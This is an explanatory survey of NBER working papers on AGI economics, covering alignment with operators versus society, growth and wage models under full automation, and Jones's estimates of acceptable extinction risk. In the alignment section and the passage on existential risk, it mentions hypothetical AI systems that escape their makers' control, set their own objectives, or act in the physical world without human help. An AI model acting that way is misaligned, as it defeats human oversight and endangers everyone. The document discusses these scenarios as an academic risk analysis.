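# NBER papers on artificial general intelligence and existential risk, 2022–2025

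## The five papers and the distinction between direct and social alignment

Many economists first circulate new work in the working paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organization. Between 2022 and 2025, a few of them used the series to write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can, and about existential risk, which in these papers means the probability that AI kills everyone. Most of that work is in five papers, which cover whose goals an AI system should serve, what would happen to growth and wages if machines could do all human work, and how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting or paying to avoid.

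According to NBER's *Working Papers* help page, the series lets authors share preliminary results and invite suggestions before publication; NBER's board does not review the papers. NBER distributes more than 1,200 a year and does not allow them to recommend policies, though authors may report what a policy would do. Some of the titles below come close to recommending one.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) separated the goals of an AI system's operator from those of society. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed growth models with AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital alone can drive growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) modeled the choice between using such AI and stopping it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) traced output and wages along several paths to AGI. *How Much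 Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimated what reducing that risk is worth.

| Paper | NBER number and date | Later publication |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Balwit | 30017, May 2022 | *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, 2024 |
| Trammell and Korinek | 31815, October 2023, revised September 2025 | *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026 |
| Jones | 31837, November 2023 | *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024 |
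| Korinek and Suh | 32255, March 2024 | None in NBER's record |
| Jones | 33602, 2025 | Chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, 2025 |

Trammell and Korinek (2020) first issued their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute before it became an NBER paper. They wrote that version for readers without a background in economics. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) continued this line of work with *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published through the Anthropic Institute in September, with scenarios that run only to 2030.

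### Earlier work and basic concepts

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) had already put AI into a growth model, treating it as the latest stage of an automation that began with the spinning jenny. Its main theme is Baumol's "cost disease," in which prices fall in sectors where productivity grows fast and those sectors shrink as a share of the economy, so that growth ends up depending on whatever is essential and hard to improve. In one of its examples, the share of tasks that are automated approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, and workers still earn about two thirds of income.

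On risk, Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asked how growth theory changes when some technologies save lives and others, such as nuclear power or pollution, threaten them. A passage from the paper, reproduced on the blog The Incidental Economist, compares research to Russian roulette because nearly every new idea raises consumption, but a rare one causes massive loss of life. The question is whether a society that is already rich should keep taking this risk. Under standard assumptions, the value of life may rise faster than consumption, in which case the optimal growth rate can be well below the feasible rate.

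The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. In developed countries it has stayed near two thirds, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. The labor share can fall even when wages don't. If an economy's income doubles from $100 to $200 while total wages stay at $67, the labor share drops from about two thirds to about a third.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose machines become 1% cheaper relative to labor. With an elasticity of 2, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by 2%, and machines take a larger share of their spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio rises by only 0.5% and the machines' share falls. Economists call inputs gross substitutes if their elasticity is above one and gross complements if it is below one. Left and right shoes, which people want only in pairs, have an elasticity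 of zero. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity between labor and capital today at one or less, and most of their review examines what happens if AI raises it.

Diminishing utility means that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. The parameter γ, the curvature of utility, sets how quickly extra consumption adds less well-being as consumption rises. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year adds as much well-being as going from $40,000 to $80,000. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, for example, going from $40,000 to $80,000 adds only half as much well-being as going from $20,000 to $40,000, and no increase beyond $40,000, however large, can add more than the increase from $20,000 to $40,000 did.

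Discounting gives less weight to benefits that come later. At 2% a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in 50 years counts as about 37 today, and a benefit of 1 every year forever counts as 50.

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, that value is $10 million, which is about the figure used in US policy. Jones divides it by the 40 years a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year.

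### How a system fails its operator

*Aligned with Whom?* is a conceptual analysis that relies on definitions and four short invented cases, with almost none of this arithmetic. Korinek and Balwit define direct alignment as the condition in which an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. Social alignment requires goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody affected. "Operator" covers whoever creates, runs and controls the system. They grant that these may be different parties, which would complicate matters. This complication arises when one company trains a model, another builds it into a product and a third uses it.

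They call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, so saying that a machine has "goals" assumes very little about it. The description is rarely useful for a rock but often useful for a walking robot, though not once the robot is sent to be scrapped.

The framework comes from the economics of delegation, where a "principal" gives a task to an "agent". In the textbook case, the agent is a worker with their own goals, and the employer, who cannot see everything the worker does, must write a contract with the right incentives. With AI, the principal has to give the agent its goals in the first place. In both cases, the agent needs some discretion to be useful, but that discretion also allows it to do harm if its goals differ from the principal's.

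Korinek and Balwit find three places where the mismatch can arise. First, the principal may choose the wrong goal, usually one too narrow to cover everything the principal wants. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network and is dismayed to learn that it also increases political polarization. Second, the principal may convey the goal badly. Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the phone calls his boss and wakes him. This example is dated, since the paper predates ChatGPT and current language models are much better at using context. Third, the system may implement the goal wrongly. Ted wants a résumé screener free of racial bias and removes race from the training data, but the model still discriminates because it picks up names, addresses and colleges that correlate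 with race.

The authors concede that nobody can cleanly separate the steps in practice. One could equally say, for example, that Ted failed to convey what he meant by "free of bias". Some techniques combine the steps on purpose. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers the goal by watching what the person does, so choosing and conveying the goal happen together.

### How a system serves its operator and harms others

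In the paper's other version of the example, Mark builds the same recommendation model, finds the same polarization, and does not change course. The system now does what its operator wants, so the failure is purely social. The two cases differ only in what Mark cares about, since the software and its effects are the same.

Korinek has since reclassified the screening example in this way. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek, 2026), a set of slides for the American Economic Association, marks a biased screening algorithm as a direct success and a social failure, whereas the 2022 paper called it a direct failure. The two classifications are compatible because the operator on the slide wants efficient screening, while Ted wanted fairness. But they reveal a practical weakness in the scheme. A regulator can measure a screener's bias but cannot easily tell whether the firm tried to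 avoid it, and the choice between better engineering and enforcement depends on whether it did.

The social failures all involve externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. Korinek and Balwit list harms from surveillance, manipulation of consumers, unfair discrimination and damage to democratic debate. They also list tools for scientific discovery, whose benefits go far beyond their developer. They include lost jobs and lower wages among the harms, which stretches the standard theory somewhat. A fall in wages is a "pecuniary" externality, meaning that it works through market prices, and textbooks usually treat it as a transfer because employers or customers gain what workers lose. Counting it as a harm therefore requires a view about who ought to have the money.

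Social alignment does not require eliminating all externalities. A firm whose AI takes customers from a rival imposes a large cost on the rival, but most societies permit this, so the system is socially aligned. Social alignment therefore depends on what society prefers. Economists often rank outcomes with a social welfare function, which gives each outcome a score. Suppose policy A gives two people 10 and 2 units of well-being and policy B gives them 5 each. A utilitarian function adds the units and ranks A higher, while a Rawlsian function counts only the worse-off person's units and ranks B higher. Voting cannot always settle the question either. Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method of combining individual rankings avoids such problems unless it lets one person dictate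 the result.

Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B and C compare. A system is socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings that people generally agree on, and the standard requires nothing where they disagree. Human rights work much like this, since they fix a few entitlements and leave the rest open. Larger groups agree on less, so alignment with all of humanity is the least demanding kind. They think it still includes avoiding human extinction.

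*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) places the paper among those that question the usual practice of matching an AI's utility function to human preferences. That seems fair for social preferences, which the paper treats as full of gaps, but the paper stays closer to that practice for a single operator.

### Remedies, and systems that nobody controls

Direct alignment requires better engineering: clearer goals, better ways to communicate them, and software that works outside its training conditions. Social alignment needs institutions, because an operator who profits from a harm has little reason to fix it. Korinek and Balwit start with impact assessments like those governments require before building a highway or an airport. They then turn to the norms that already bind operators, from professional disapproval to criminal law. The law that forbids a civilian to kill, for example,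 also forbids programming a robot to kill. Governments could ban uses that are too harmful to allow and tax harmful uses that have some value, such as tracking individuals or automation that destroys jobs. Revenue from a tax on automation could go to the displaced workers.

Some harms, such as mass surveillance, call for new norms. When surveillance took many hours of human labor, governments reserved it for important suspects, so legal limits on mass surveillance would have been redundant. Cheap AI removed the protection that this need for labor provided. The paper's most distinctive proposal is to impose norms on AI systems directly as well as on their operators. For example, an unscrupulous lender has less room to discriminate if its software must pass a test for bias, and an algorithm is easier to test than the separate judgments of many loan officers.

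Much of this is the ordinary theory of externalities. A factory can run exactly as its owner wishes and still poison a river, and the remedy is again a tax or a standard. The distinction is useful mainly because writers on AI alignment often left "we" undefined. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had called an AI aligned with an operator if it tries to do what the operator wants. Korinek and Balwit point out that the operator may want something that does great damage to others. In that case progress on direct alignment makes things worse, because a reliable tool lets the operator do more harm than an unreliable one. The same problem applies to extinction. In slides from August 2025, Jones names bad actors as one of two versions of existential risk, with the example of someone who uses an AI to design a highly lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks.

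The scheme is less helpful when the operator cannot control the system. A machine that escapes its makers and kills everyone, including them, is both directly and socially misaligned. A tax or fine on the operator would do little to prevent this, because no court would be left to collect damages after an extinction and the operator's own life was already at stake. The paper recommends imposing norms on the AI itself when well-meaning operators have not solved direct alignment, but someone still has to convey the norm to the system and get the system to follow it, and those are two of the three steps that had failed. The 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposed building agents that can recognize which behavior a community accepts. This is a research program for addressing that problem, not yet a solution.

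The 2022 paper warns about much more capable systems but does not analyze them. It predicts that misalignment will matter more as people delegate more often, with higher stakes and less oversight, and asks how society will manage stronger systems if it already struggles with present ones. It also says that nobody should build a superhuman AI that displaces all labor without first making sure that people have the means to live. Korinek went further in 2026, describing a sequence from tool to advisor to delegated agent to autonomous actor and remarking that economics has "barely begun" to think about the last two. An autonomous actor, as he describes it, interprets or sets its own objectives, so it is no longer obvious who the operator is. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) also starts from principals and agents, but asks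 whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict.

*Aligned with Whom?* gives no estimate of costs. Ted, Mark and Tim are invented, and the paper asserts that social networks increase polarization without measuring by how much. Setting the tax on tracking would require an estimate of the harm in dollars, and deciding whether to spend the next million on engineering or regulation would require knowing how often each kind of failure occurs. The paper treats human extinction as something nearly everyone wants to avoid, but gives no probability for it.

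## Growth and wages when machines can do all work

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate and workers receive a roughly constant share of income. Both patterns have held up well since. Trammell and Korinek ask what would happen to these patterns if AI took over producing goods and services, doing research, or both. They don't assign probabilities to these cases.

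In their 2023 abstract, Trammell and Korinek wrote that AI able to improve itself would speed up growth further. In their September 2025 revision, they write more cautiously that automating research may not produce the acceleration by itself. They also added to the abstract that wages may rise or fall.

### Capital that reproduces itself

Growth today depends on making workers more productive. Labor and capital are at best weak substitutes, so a firm that keeps adding machines but not workers gets less and less from each new machine. A country can turn part of its output into machines but not into workers, so labor is the scarcer input and limits output. Technology has made workers about 2% more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution, and capital has grown along with output.

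Now suppose that a machine can do anything a worker can. Output is then

Y = AK + BL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. Because people can turn output into machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Suppose an economy has an output of 100, workers produce and earn 60 of it, and A is 0.5. If people save 30% of output, they build 30 new machines, which add 15 to the next year's output. They save 30% of that year's 115, and the new machines add another 17.25. If machines don't wear out, output grows by the saving rate times A, or 15% a year. Growth stays at that rate because the new machines need no workers. After 20 years output is about 1,640. Workers still earn 60, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to less than 4%, and it keeps falling toward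 zero.

In this example A stays fixed. In practice, once labor no longer limits output, inventors have the most to gain from making better machines, so A should rise and the growth rate should rise with it. Trammell and Korinek show that people would not cut their saving fast enough to undo this, unless their willingness to postpone consumption shrank without limit as they got richer.

The result does not require rapid progress in AI. As long as someone can build a machine that does all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. The argument does not establish when this will happen, and the economic data up to 2025 showed no sign of the change. Growth was not speeding up, and labor and capital were still gross complements.

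### A fixed resource

A common objection is that natural resources will stop this kind of growth. Trammell and Korinek therefore add a resource in fixed supply, "land" for short, that earns a constant share of income. Call capital's share α. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, at rate g, and contributes α times g to growth. Technology contributes g_A, and land contributes nothing because its supply is fixed. So

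g = g_A + αg, which gives g = g_A/(1 − α).

If technology improves at a rate g_A of 1% a year and α is 33%, close to capital's share of income today, growth is 1%/(1 − 0.33), or about 1.5% a year. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so if machines replaced all labor, α could rise to 95%. Growth would then be 1%/(1 − 0.95), or 20% a year, even with g_A unchanged, because almost everything that production requires could be built from earlier output.

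The 20% growth rate is sensitive to the resource share. Growth would be 10% if land earned 10% of income, and 5% if it earned 20%. The share could also rise over time if resources were hard to replace, which would slow growth. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is far off, partly because people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface.

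### Why automated research may not be enough

Research differs from production because new ideas get harder to find. In the standard model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−β) × L^λ, where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The parameter β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how well research scales with more researchers. If machines replace the researchers, research grows with the capital stock, which grows with A × L. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β) × L^λ, so technology can sustain its own growth only if λ is at least as large as β.

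Jones and three co-authors have estimated that λ is about a third of β for the economy as a whole. At that value, automating research produces a burst of progress that fades unless the population grows. With a growing population, automation raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate, without making growth explosive.

Other estimates of the ratio are higher. It is about 3/5 after allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability as their number grew. AI avoids this problem because one can copy the best model. The ratio is about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software. Values above 1 would mean explosive growth if chips or software were the only thing research needed. Trammell and Korinek point out that research may also need information from real economic activity, such as what people learn on the job, and that this information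 grows only as fast as the economy. Firms may also invest less in inventions if rivals can make them obsolete almost at once.

Even a temporary burst could be large. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months. A burst on this scale might last long enough for researchers to invent the machines that automate everything else.

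Automating production as well makes an explosion much easier. The condition weakens from λ > β to λ/(1 − α) > β, because better technology now raises output, the extra output becomes capital, and the capital does more research. If λ is a third of β, capital's share of production income would have to exceed two thirds, about double its present level. When the condition holds, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, so some limit outside the model would presumably slow growth first.

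### Wages and the passage on existential risk

A collapsing labor share does not determine what happens to wages. In the example above, wages stayed flat because machines and workers were perfect substitutes. If people remain even slightly different from machines, they become the scarce input and their wages rise rapidly with output. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration, in which newcomers with different skills raise total pay for the existing workforce, though they may hurt the workers they most resemble.

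Wages can also fall, because owners may move capital out of the tools that make workers productive and into robots that need no workers. In the paper's model, wages rise only if technology that helps workers improves at more than α/(1 − α) times the rate of robot technology, which is half that rate when α is one third. The outlook for wages is worse if production also depends on a resource in fixed supply. Wages then tend to zero if machines are perfect substitutes for people and all progress goes into machines.

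The revised paper discusses existential risk in only one paragraph, in its conclusion, and none of its equations include a probability of extinction. Trammell and Korinek describe existential risk as the most extreme economic transformation, a complete end to economic activity, and call the power to speed up growth a reasonable proxy for the power to do damage. They warn that automated research could accelerate without showing up in economic statistics, while automated production would give AI systems the means to act on the physical world without human help. They add that too much caution could increase long-term risk by delaying useful technology, but the paper has a question mark where the citation for this claim should be.

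### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh study the transition to full automation, when machines can do some tasks but not others. They divide work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computation a machine would need. Both machines and people can do the tasks below a certain frontier in this ranking, while only people can do those above it. The frontier rises at a steady pace. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can add to output.

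Automation can both raise and lower wages. It lets plentiful capital do more tasks, which raises output and the value of the work only people can do. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. Labor stays scarce as long as capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. With ten units of capital per worker, labor stops being scarce once machines can do about 91% (10/11) of all tasks. From then on, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. In the paper's illustration of this case, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

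More capital pushes this point further away, so the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. If task complexity has no upper bound, some human work always remains, and wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. With the paper's parameter values, the limit is 18% of the remaining human tasks per year. Up to 9%, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wage growth declines because capital accumulates too slowly, and above 18% wages eventually collapse. If complexity does have an upper bound, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines eventually reach it, and wages then fall to the return on capital, however much people save.

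Korinek and Suh took the dates for their AGI scenarios from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI; machines take over 1% of remaining tasks a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| AGI in 20 years | Growth climbs to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
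| AGI in 5 years | The same acceleration, sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |

In a fourth simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail that only people can do. Wages collapse at first and start growing again around year 9, when enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce.

The paper's parameters imply that wages fall by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output at the start to 0.5 after the collapse. But the 0.5 is the assumed productivity of capital, and the 18% growth rate depends on the same number. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek accept that wages may fall but point out that present-day data cannot show how far, because the same data fit other versions of the model in which a worker produces more, or less, after full automation. Korinek is an author of both papers.

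Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on growth and wages. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even without AGI, labor stops being scarce after 25 years, and the economy eventually stagnates. The result differs from the 20% growth calculated above because this extension leaves out the steady improvement in technology which that calculation assumed. When they instead let machines do research, technology improves so quickly that wages recover from any collapse and then explode along with output, shortly after year 10 in the simulation. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to operate, but say that a model combining them is beyond the scope of their paper.

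In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start to slow automation after year 14, and wages would keep rising. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of the output it could have had.

Korinek and Suh mention existential risk when they review other work, but they do not model catastrophe. The household in their model plans for an infinite future and is certain to survive. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the paper's abstract with the comment "The best paper on these topics so far?"

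### Smaller estimates and near-term scenarios

Other economists expect far less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by about 0.7% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks AI would take over in that time, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 15%. Korinek replies that this described the AI of 2024. That is a fair objection to the two inputs, which depend on what AI can do and how cheaply, but not to the method of multiplying them, which Korinek has since used himself.

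Most forecasters are closer to Acemoglu than to the models of full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%. Typical baseline forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

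Korinek and colleagues put these views into one model in scenarios published in September 2026. They multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect, how much people use it on those tasks, the gain from each use, and labor's share of income. In the middle scenario, 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.6 gives a productivity gain of about 3% by 2030. The publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to the company that sells the AI model Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although the authors say the views are their own.

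| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage relative to the path without AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, same comparison | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the modest scenario, AI raises productivity by 0.7% by 2030, as much as Acemoglu estimates for a whole decade. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so the owners of capital receive essentially all of the gain. The average wage in that scenario depends on how quickly capital grows as automation proceeds. It ends up 9.2% below the path without AI if capital is slow to expand, and 30.1% above it if capital expands freely.

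Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. They asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

Faster research contributes very little, even in the extreme scenario, where it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. This is largely a result of the model's assumptions. AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so it raises research spending only in proportion to GDP. A 5% rise in GDP would lift annual productivity growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Ideas also get harder to find, and their benefits take decades to build up. Most importantly, new ideas in the model do not improve AI itself. The pace of AI progress is assumed in each scenario, including any progress that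 comes from AI doing AI research. The paper describes its estimate of the research effect as probably a lower bound.

The model also excludes rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Korinek and colleagues explicitly leave out catastrophic risks too, though they say these could be important in any of the three scenarios.

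## Jones's 2023 model of when to use or stop AI

The growth models above leave out catastrophe. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones weighs faster growth from AI against the risk that it causes human extinction. He asks when shutting down such an AI would be worthwhile, setting aside how anyone would do it.

### Using AI for a while and then stopping

In the simpler of his two models, a planner chooses T, the number of years to run the AI. Running it for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the risk of extinction per year. To keep the arithmetic easy, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then consume the same amount every year forever, and death counts as zero. The planner therefore wants to make

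e^(−δT) × u(c)

as large as possible, where c is consumption after T years of growth and u(c) is the well-being a person gets from it in a year.

One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to well-being. The planner should stop when the loss equals the gain, so that δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

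The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate don't matter, because they scale the loss and the gain equally.

In the United States today, the left side is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the right side is 10, so people should start using the AI. In the cases Jones works out, the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when the left side reaches 10.

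How long this takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility. With γ = 1 and consumption c measured as a multiple of today's, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth, the 55-fold increase takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones said the result surprised him in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a May 2024 article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow.

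With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption, c, is only 57% above today's. The planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% existential risk. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk.

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. This is below 6, so with a γ of 1 or more the planner should stop at once. With γ = 1 and a δ of 1%, the planner would use AI for 40 years. The break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones says that his figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart.

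Under the rule, the acceptable level of risk also differs between rich and poor people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years and would accept at most 0.8%. Jones told SIEPR that poorer countries may therefore be more willing to take the risk. He also worried that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

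### A single gamble

The second model avoids the made-up yearly risk. Society either adopts the AI permanently or never uses it, and δ now stands for a one-time probability that everyone dies at the moment of adoption. Jones calculates the highest δ worth accepting. If U₀ is the total discounted well-being of all future years without AI, and U₁ is the total with AI if humanity survives, adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀. The limit is

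δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

Life without AI is better in this model than in the simple one, because consumption still grows by 2% a year. Mortality is 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The model discounts future well-being at 2% a year, with 1% for mortality and 1% for impatience, net of births.

For example, when γ = 2, yearly well-being is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Without AI, total well-being is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325. In a singularity, which makes consumption infinite immediately, the total is 7/0.02 = 350. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. With 10% growth instead of a singularity, the total is about 342 and the highest acceptable risk falls to 4.9%.

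| Highest acceptable one-time risk | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Singularity | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Singularity, mortality halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

The risk limits for a singularity stay low at γ = 2 and γ = 3 because people are already close to the ceiling on well-being. Infinite consumption would raise well-being by only a sixth from today's level when γ is 2, and by a twelfth when γ is 3. At γ = 1 or below, well-being has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

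### Longer lives

AI that speeds up research might also cure diseases. The lower half of the table assumes that it cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The model then discounts future well-being at only 1.5% a year. With γ = 2, the total for a singularity rises from 350 to 7/0.015 = 467, and the acceptable risk rises from 7.1% to 30%. Growth contributes little to this, since by the same formula halving mortality would justify a risk of 26% even if growth stayed at 2%.

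The ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, because each new year is worth as much as the others. A summary of Jones's May 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, describes the choice as "lives vs lives" rather than lives against consumption.

In Jones's model, people who care more about the future accept less existential risk from AI if it doesn't reduce mortality, but more if it does. Without mortality gains, lowering the discount rate reduces the limit on acceptable risk for a singularity at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. The limit would fall to zero if the future counted fully, since no finite gain is worth risking an infinite future. With mortality gains, lowering the discount rate raises the limit to 91%. In this example, the future is discounted at 0.55% a year without AI but only 0.05% with it, so a constant stream of well-being is worth eleven times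 as much with AI.

Much of that increase comes from population growth. The birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person in full. Jones also gives an example without permanent growth, in which the number of births is fixed and everyone lives twice as long. The population then doubles once, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

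The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, extended this reasoning by letting AI also raise births. If population growth rises from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%, and faster growth pushes it above 100%, which makes no sense. If each extra person adds less to the total than the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly the added value declines.

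The 25–30% range does not depend on population in this way. Tom Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the range using the example of one person. Someone who discounts their future at 1% a year and faces 1% annual mortality can expect the equivalent of 50 full years. Halving mortality raises this to 67, so that person would accept a 25% risk of death for the longer life, even without considering future generations. The argument assumes that AI would double lifespans, but the model includes no evidence that it would.

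### How curved is utility?

If people don't live longer, the answer depends almost entirely on γ. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), explosive growth outweighs the risk in Jones's model only if utility is nearly logarithmic or people expect to live much longer.

Jones prefers values of γ above 1 because much of the economics literature uses them and because he finds it unappealing that a planner with γ of 1 or less would accept almost certain extinction for a singularity.

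Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned this choice in slides on Jones's later paper, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025). In Jones's framework, a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a statistical life by γ + 1/6 percent, where 6 is again today's value of a year of life. The studies Lashkari cites find that a 1% rise in income raises it by 0.5% to 1%. Subtracting 1/6 leaves a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8.

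Lashkari's sources imply that the value of a life rises by 40% to 100% if consumption doubles, whereas with γ = 2 it more than quadruples. Jones takes the value of life from data on what people pay for safety, but his cautious results require it to rise with income much faster than it does in those sources.

Lashkari's range also has a strange consequence. With γ = 0.5, the value of a year of life in the simple model is 4/√c + 2, which falls as people get richer. It never reaches 10, so the planner never stops the AI, and extinction eventually becomes certain. Few people would endorse that outcome, which helps Jones's case, but this objection is to the conclusion and doesn't explain the data.

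Both could be right if γ is not constant. The studies compare people at today's incomes, while the model depends on the value of consumption at 50 or more times today's level. Well-being could rise steadily over the observed range and still level off at higher incomes. Jones's formula rules this out because it uses a single γ for all incomes.

The ceiling might also rise. Houlden relays a point from the growth theorist Philip Trammell that a person with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If new products keep raising the ceiling, growth is worth more than it is in the model. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth* thought the result nearly restated the assumption, since people who care little about enormously good futures will not accept much risk to reach them.

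### Waiting and learning

Jones lists delay among the things his model leaves out. If safety research can lower the risk, it may be best to wait until the research stops helping and only then apply his rule.

Houlden added delay to the simple model. He first let the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off and spread the risk over time. In the case closest to Jones's 40-year result, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. The original model exaggerates the case for AI because its only alternative to AI is no growth.

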